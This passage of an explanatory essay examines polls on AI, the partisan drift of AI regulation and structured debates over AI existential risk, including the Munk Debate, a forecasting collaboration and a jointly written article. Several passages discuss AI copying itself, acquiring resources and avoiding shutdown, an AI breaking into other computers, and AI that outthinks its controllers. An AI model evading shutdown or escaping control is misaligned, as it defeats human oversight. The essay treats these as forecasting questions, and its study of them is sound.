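| Poll | Question, in substance | Result | Reported by |
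|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September 2025 | Should government keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly? | 80 per cent agreed | Gold |
| Edelman, November 2025 | Are you confident about AI, and do you want more of it in everyday life? | 32 per cent were confident, 17 per cent wanted more | Weigel |
| Gallup, 2026 | Do you favour or oppose building AI data centres in your area? | 70 per cent opposed | Campaign Legal Center |
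| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Will AI do society more harm or more good? | Two-thirds expected more harm | NDTV Profit |

Gallup's question mentions that rules could slow development, but does not specify the rules. People who want a light national framework and people who want compulsory testing in every state could both agree with it, so Leading the Future and Public First could each claim the support of the 80 per cent.

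Opposition to data centres is another separate question. Voters approved restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, by Stan's count. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* adds that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. People who oppose a data centre nearby mostly worry about the environment and their quality of life, and may have no opinion on superintelligence, so the votes are better evidence of attitudes to local building than to national AI policy.

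A voter can also hold a strong opinion and never vote on it. If 670 of 1,000 voters expect AI to do more harm than good, but 640 of those would have chosen the same candidate had nobody mentioned AI, the issue changes only 30 votes. That is enough to decide a very close race, but not a safe seat. A politician who looks only at the 67 per cent will overestimate the danger of ignoring the issue.

In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. But people tend to say yes when asked whether a particular issue mattered, and they can say the same about prices, immigration and health care. The answer also doesn't show which way the issue moved them, since a builder who wants the work could call data centres a major factor too. Asking voters to name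 the one issue that mattered most, without suggesting any, would give a better idea of how many votes depended on AI.

### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

At the end of 2025, worry about AI was bipartisan. Pew found that about half of Republicans and a nearly identical share of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. Both super PAC networks were built on the assumption that the issue crossed party lines, with one arm for each party. Some of Trump's supporters, including conservatives worried about children, religion and work, opposed his efforts to stop state regulation.

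The election strained that arrangement. Many Democrats campaigned against "Big Tech" and won. Greg Casar, who leads the progressives in the House, said afterwards that the new Democratic majority must protect Americans from "AI billionaires". Trump had tied his party to rapid AI development, and the White House joined that autumn's online attacks on safety groups. Republican voters may come to see support for AI regulation as support for Democrats, even if they share the worries behind it.

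Opinion on climate change split along party lines in this way. In the late 1990s, just under half of both Republicans and Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only around two-fifths of Republicans. The evidence for warming had become stronger, so evidence alone does not explain why the parties moved apart. Politicians and commentators in each party had begun to treat views on it as a mark of party loyalty.

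AI could take longer to divide the parties, because members of each party have reasons to disagree with one another. Democrats from districts that depend on technology companies want investment, and Republicans such as Celeste Maloy of Utah have proposed testing AI systems for nuclear risks. Protecting children from chatbots could also stay popular in both parties while data centres or rules for the most capable models become partisan.

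If AI regulation becomes partisan, arguments about the content of a law will matter less. In experiments published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students a generous or a strict welfare policy. When he told them which party supported it, they mostly followed their own party, even if the policy contradicted their usual views, and they denied that the party had influenced them. A conservative who feared uncontrolled AI might reject a testing law because Democrats had proposed it, and sincerely believe he had judged it on its merits.

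## Attempts at structured debate between opponents

A few people who disagree about AI have looked for formats that, unlike campaign advertisements, give them a reason to describe their opponents fairly. Between 2023 and 2026 they argued on a stage in Toronto, in an eight-week forecasting project, in a jointly written article and in open letters. Some learned to state the other side's case almost as well as their own, but very few changed their minds about the danger of AI.

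### The Munk Debate: a vote before and after

On 22 June 2023, four scientists debated the resolution that "AI research and development poses an existential threat" before a sold-out audience at Roy Thomson Hall. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. LeCun argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute. Tegmark had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and he and Bengio were leading supporters of its pause letter, whose premise LeCun rejected.

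The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained votes won. About two-thirds agreed with the resolution at the start. Only 3 per cent of the audience changed their opinion, according to Munk Debates (2023), while the blog Global Nerdy reported that the opponents won with a gain of 4 per cent. On either figure, LeCun and Mitchell won even though a large majority still considered AI an existential threat.

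A change this small may not show that anyone was persuaded. Suppose 2,600 people voted at the start and 67 per cent supported the resolution. If 217 supporters then went home before the second vote, support would fall to 64 per cent without anyone changing sides. More people could also have changed sides than the result suggests, since a net change of 3 percentage points could come from 10 per cent moving one way and 7 per cent the other.

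The resolution also did not specify how large a risk counts as a threat. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 50 per cent could both vote yes, and a third person who also puts it at 1 per cent could vote no.

Scoring a debate by votes gained encourages the debaters to persuade the audience rather than each other. If Bengio had conceded that LeCun was right about how far current systems are from human intelligence, he would have helped the audience understand the dispute, but he might have lost the debate. The scoring did not reward debaters for restating the other side's view accurately or for saying what evidence would change their minds. The format did make LeCun and Bengio listen to each other's answers, which an exchange of newspaper quotations does not.

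### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

That spring, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American research group, had run a much slower project called an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree in advance how to locate or test their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

The project followed a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, had failed to persuade one another about extinction risk. Some readers, including Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments. FRI therefore recruited a smaller group and gave it more time. The group consisted of 11 "sceptics" (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew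 the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

The participants worked for eight weeks in April and May 2023, and FRI paid them by the hour. The median sceptic spent 80 hours, while the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and each had a video call with someone from the other group every two weeks. On these calls they had to summarise each other's views and then look for a "crux", a question whose answer would change somebody's mind. Moderators ran most of the calls and stepped in a few times when the discussion became combative.

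The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world's yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

The discussions contributed little even to that small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the way governments and the public had begun to respond to AI. One went from 60 to 30 per cent, partly because of a public statement by "most of the leading figures", apparently the extinction statement that Altman and Amodei had signed. The statement was meant to raise concern, but this participant took it as a sign that people in power were paying attention.

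The project did much better on mutual understanding. At the end, FRI asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides. The concerned participants summarised the sceptics' case much as the sceptics did themselves: extinction would require many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the arguments that AI could do it are mostly theoretical. The sceptics summarised the concerned participants' case about as accurately. Some people in both groups complained that the others misunderstood them, and three concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group. But ignorance of the other side's arguments can't explain most of the gap between the two groups' estimates of 0.12 and 20 per cent.

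### How to score a crux

The participants and FRI's staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising ones, nearly all of which were due to resolve by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by how much each possible answer would change a person's estimated probability of catastrophe, weighted by how likely that answer was.

They give the example of Alice, who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. She also thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28 per cent. If it doesn't, she has to lower it to about 15.7 per cent, because the two possibilities must average out to her present 20:

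0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 ≈ 20.

The score uses a logarithmic scale, which gives changes among very small probabilities more weight than plain subtraction would. If an answer moves someone from an old estimate *p* to a new estimate *q*, the size of the change is

*q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

With logarithms to base 10, "yes" changes Alice's view by 0.00797 and "no" by 0.00267. The value of the question is the weighted average:

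0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 ≈ 0.0045.

Learning for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe would score 0.217 for Alice on the same scale. Her question scores about 2 per cent of that, similar to the concerned group's better cruxes.

A question can be informative to one person without bringing two people closer together, so FRI also measured whether knowing the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could replicate by itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Knowing the answer would reduce a typical pair's gap from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5, a reduction of about 5 per cent.

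The table gives median estimates for six of the questions. FRI took each median separately, so the figures in a row do not have to average out as Alice's do.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: concerned, sceptics | Concerned group's risk estimate if it happens, if not | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens, if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 23% | 1%, 0.10% |
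| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32% | 0.10%, 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 30%, 5% | 28%, 17% | 1%, 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 19% | 0.20%, 0.12% |
| Six-month pause in AI development | 5%, 3% | 9%, 22% | 0.09%, 0.10% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 24% | 0.12%, 0.10% |

Each group was strongly influenced by the people it already trusted. The concerned participants would change their minds if alignment researchers did, and the sceptics would if superforecasters did, although neither group had changed its views much after weeks of talking to the other. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly reasonable, because if a person you respect changes their mind, they have probably learned something. But it also means that each community can wait for its own members to change their minds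 first.

In the pause row, the concerned group's estimate of the risk is much lower if the world manages the six-month pause proposed by the Future of Life Institute, while the sceptics' estimate hardly changes. The pause itself might not reduce the risk by that much, since a world able to agree on one would probably be more careful in other ways too.

### Why the answers by 2030 explain so little

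Part of the reason is that a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect to be much more worried soon. If she saw a 20 per cent chance of raising her estimate to 1 per cent by 2030, her estimate today would have to be at least 0.2 per cent. People who are confident in their view can therefore say what would change their minds while being nearly certain that it won't happen.

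The two groups were much closer about the distant future. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in almost all economically relevant areas by 2100. The concerned group put the chance of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years at 40 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 30. These outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly. The concerned group reasoned from the many species that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

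The "sceptics" sound less complacent than their label suggests. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that governments should respond the same way to a 1 per cent chance of losing most of humanity as to a 25 per cent chance. People whose estimates of the probability of extinction differ by a factor of more than a hundred can apparently still agree on much of the policy.

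None of the cruxes appears to have been officially resolved by late 2026. The attack on Hugging Face does not settle the question about METR, because an AI can break into other computers without replicating or avoiding shutdown. The mathematics question may be closer to a "yes", depending on its exact terms, since developers have claimed major proofs. If the answer is "yes", the two groups' median estimates would stay at about 20 and 0.12 per cent, where they ended the project, even though both groups thought the event unlikely.

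The record of short-term predictions hasn't shown which group deserves more trust either. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts from the 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI's progress at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts expected AI to win gold in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, but AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025.

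### Opponents write an article together

Two widely read forecasts appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes a future in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change the economy. The two sides debated several times. The AI Futures Project, on the *AI 2027* side, also published a long rebuttal, *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*, which disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims but thanks them for putting so much effort into the debates.

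In November 2025 the five of them published an article in *Asterisk* with Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists 11 points of agreement, and the last nine depend on the first two. The first is that AI will behave like a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can. The second is that AI would not behave like one if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade.

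The second point is a real concession by Narayanan and Kapoor, because they say their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. It meets the test of openness to evidence better than almost anything else in the public dispute. But they risk little by making it now, since they don't expect strong AGI in that time.

The remaining points cover forecasts and policy. All six expected AI to score at expert level on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and none would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that current AI should not control critical systems, and that developers should have to publish their safety measures and accept independent audits. They also wanted governments to watch for a secret "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI inside one company.

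They continued to disagree about what happens next:

| Question | AI 2027 | AI as Normal Technology |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Median estimates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon, and only through long contact with the real world |
| What limits progress once AI does AI research? | Less and less, so progress accelerates sharply | Slow feedback from the outside world |
| Do high benchmark scores mean AI can do the job? | Some are important evidence | Mostly not |
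| Can people control AI that isn't aligned? | Only while it is fairly weak | Other safeguards can do much of the work |

Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini were able to agree partly because nobody had planned to. In July 2025 they attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. They looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find hardly any. Carlini then wrote a draft based on his conversations with everyone, and the others rewrote it until each side accepted the description of its own view. They also defined strong AGI before arguing about it and postponed discussing the distant future, about which they disagree "wildly".

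A compromise on the larger question would have been harder. A guide on Narayanan and Kapoor's site, AI as Normal Technology, has one section on why it is difficult to find a "middle ground" with AI 2027 and another on how hard it is to understand one worldview from inside another. The joint article avoids the problem by separating the conclusions supported by only one worldview from those supported by both.

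Opponents who agree can still be wrong. All six expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Within a year, the mathematical claims of 2026 cast doubt on that forecast, if mathematics counts as science and the systems worked without much human direction. A reader also raised the crux problem below the article, asking what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's view. The group said it was working on measures that would help answer this.

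### Pinker and Alexander exchange letters

In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on the existential risk from AI. Pinker declined in an open letter in *Quillette*, which the Chinese news site IT之家 summarised in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. He regarded such debates as a spectator sport and argued that stories such as the "paperclip maximiser", an AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips, confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate.

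Pinker conceded that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He thought it ironic that many people driving the race came from the community that had warned about it. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, but thinks careful safety engineering, independent oversight and human control will do more to reduce these risks than predictions of doom. Alexander puts the chance of extinction from AI at 20 per cent and wants safety research and an international agreement to slow development.

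Alexander replied with his own open letter, which quotes Pinker's first argument at length. Pinker thinks predictions of doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can know only what observation and experiment have revealed, however cleverly it reasons.

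Pinker had explained this more fully in earlier exchanges that Hanania reproduced in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*. He accepts that general intelligence exists in people, in the sense that those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But he compares it to an overall rating for cars. A car with a better engine often has a better suspension too, but that correlation doesn't explain how engines work or show whether anyone can build a "supervehicle".

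Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, even if the word is unclear in borderline cases. It may be unclear whether a tall, thin person is bigger than a short, fat one, but a cruise ship is bigger than both. He cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI systems' scores on a benchmark. He also points to Pinker's past doubts about AI progress. In 2022, when Gary Marcus showed that language models failed at simple sums about trophies, Alexander predicted that larger models would succeed. Pinker doubted it, but GPT-4 succeeded. In 2023 Pinker doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially".

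This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI is about to stop improving. If successive models keep getting better at nearly everything, critics need a reason to expect them to stop just below human ability. It is less effective against the second half of Pinker's argument. Scores on language and programming tests don't show how quickly a very intelligent system could learn things that require experiments, and even Amodei, who is much more worried than Pinker, thinks the need for experiments will slow progress in biology considerably. But Pinker weakens his case by describing superintelligence as "perfect omniscience", because a safety advocate needs to believe only that a system could outthink the people trying to control it.

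Pinker apologised for any offence his social media posts had given, but denied that he had made personal attacks and said he had mainly contributed arguments. Alexander disagreed. He praised the letter as reasonable and charitable, but called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". He said he would have liked to read Pinker's posts back to him on stage and watch him "squirm".

Pinker sounded different in an older text that wasn't addressed to a believer. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him calling discussions of AI's existential threat "unmoored" from biology, psychology and "real AI", and linking the people involved to a movement that had gone from preventing malaria to "seeding the galaxy with supercomputers". Bengio would not recognise himself in that description. Pinker also complains in the same passage that advocates build long chains of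 doubtful assumptions, which is close to what FRI's sceptics said and what their opponents could fairly repeat. He could have made that argument without the remark about supercomputers.

Alexander's conduct was mixed too. He answered the arguments before turning to Pinker's honour, as the second test of good faith requires. But he admitted that seeking truth was not his reason for proposing the debate, and joked that he had chosen it only because duels were illegal. Both men agreed that live debates are a bad way to find out what is true.

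Their disagreement was at least four years old by then. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* describes emails from 2022 in which Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Alexander was more impressed by its abilities. Pinker has since changed his mind about what language models can do, but not about extinction. Similarly, FRI's forecasters could agree about capabilities and still disagree about the consequences.

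### What podcast guests disagree about

All of these exchanges needed opponents who were willing to take part. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) instead compared people who may never have met, using 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-form interview programme about science and technology, from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, along with the premises supporting them. The models also filled in premises that an argument needed but the speaker had left unstated.

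The models sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on the same topic and looked for incompatible premises. They separated "root" disagreements from those that would disappear once a root disagreement was resolved. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but their root disagreements are over whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

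The table shows each type's share of root disagreements, with its share of all premises in brackets. If people disagreed about every type equally often, the two figures would match.

| Type | Existential risk | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) |
| Forecasts | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) |
| Current facts | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) |
| Values | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) |

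The speakers mostly agreed about the present and disagreed about how AI works and where it is going. Values mattered more in arguments about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a companion app, said that conversation with AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman questioned whether comfort from a machine is the kind of connection people should want, though he did not dispute her measurements. About a third of the disagreements on this topic concerned values, but there were too few conclusions to be confident that this was more than chance.

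Koçak and colleagues conclude that disagreements about existential risk and jobs are not mainly moral, and cite FRI's project as independent support. Neither study is well suited to showing that. FRI asked how likely a catastrophe was, and values should not affect an honest answer. Whether the risk is high or low likewise depends mainly on facts and forecasts. Values enter when people decide whether a 5 per cent risk justifies delaying cures, and a study of that question might have produced very different results. Even in Koçak and colleagues' study, two of the four root disagreements the models found between Altman and the investor Ray Dalio on jobs were about values, including whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent help for those it harms.

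Fridman's guests are not a fair sample of the public or of AI's critics, and people concerned mainly with discrimination or labour may be harder to find on a programme about science and technology. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had any reservation about 196 of them. This is evidence that the extraction was reliable, but not that the models later classified disagreements correctly. Two of the three models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leaders are parties to the dispute. There is no sign that this affected the results, but it would be easy to check by repeating the analysis with other models.

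### Why few people argue this way

The four exchanges gave participants an opponent to answer, a more or less agreed question and a record that others could consult. FRI hid its participants' names in the published report, which may have made it easier for them to admit doubt. The rules otherwise differed a good deal:

| Exchange | People arguing | Did they have to state the other side's view? | Did they have to say what would change their minds? |
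|---|---|---|---|
| Munk Debate | 4 | No | No |
| FRI's project | 22 | Yes | Yes, in probabilities |
| Joint article | 5, with a go-between | In effect, because everyone had to accept the text | Partly |
| Open letters | 2 | No | No |

The formats with the strictest rules produced the best mutual understanding, but their participants were also unusual. FRI chose people partly for being collaborative, and Kapoor and Kokotajlo had already volunteered to debate each other. A senator or campaigner who spent 31 hours learning to state an opponent's case would have to give up other work, and might annoy supporters who wanted that opponent beaten.

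Audiences are probably more interested in a confrontational debate than in a long report on forecasting questions. When Alexander challenged Pinker, podcasters and debating societies sent him many offers to host the debate before Pinker had replied. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Shapira and Wright later discussed whether Pinker "owed" people a debate.

None of the heads of the largest AI companies took part in any of the four. LeCun was a senior scientist at Meta when he spoke in Toronto, and Carlini worked at Anthropic, but neither ran his company. An executive has more to lose from a candid answer than a professor, because investors, regulators and opposing lawyers will read it. Executives still make public claims that they could turn into cruxes. Amodei thinks competition makes companies careless, while Zuckerberg thinks liability makes them careful. Each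 could write down how many incidents like the one at Hugging Face he expects in the next year under current law, and what number would lead him to reconsider.
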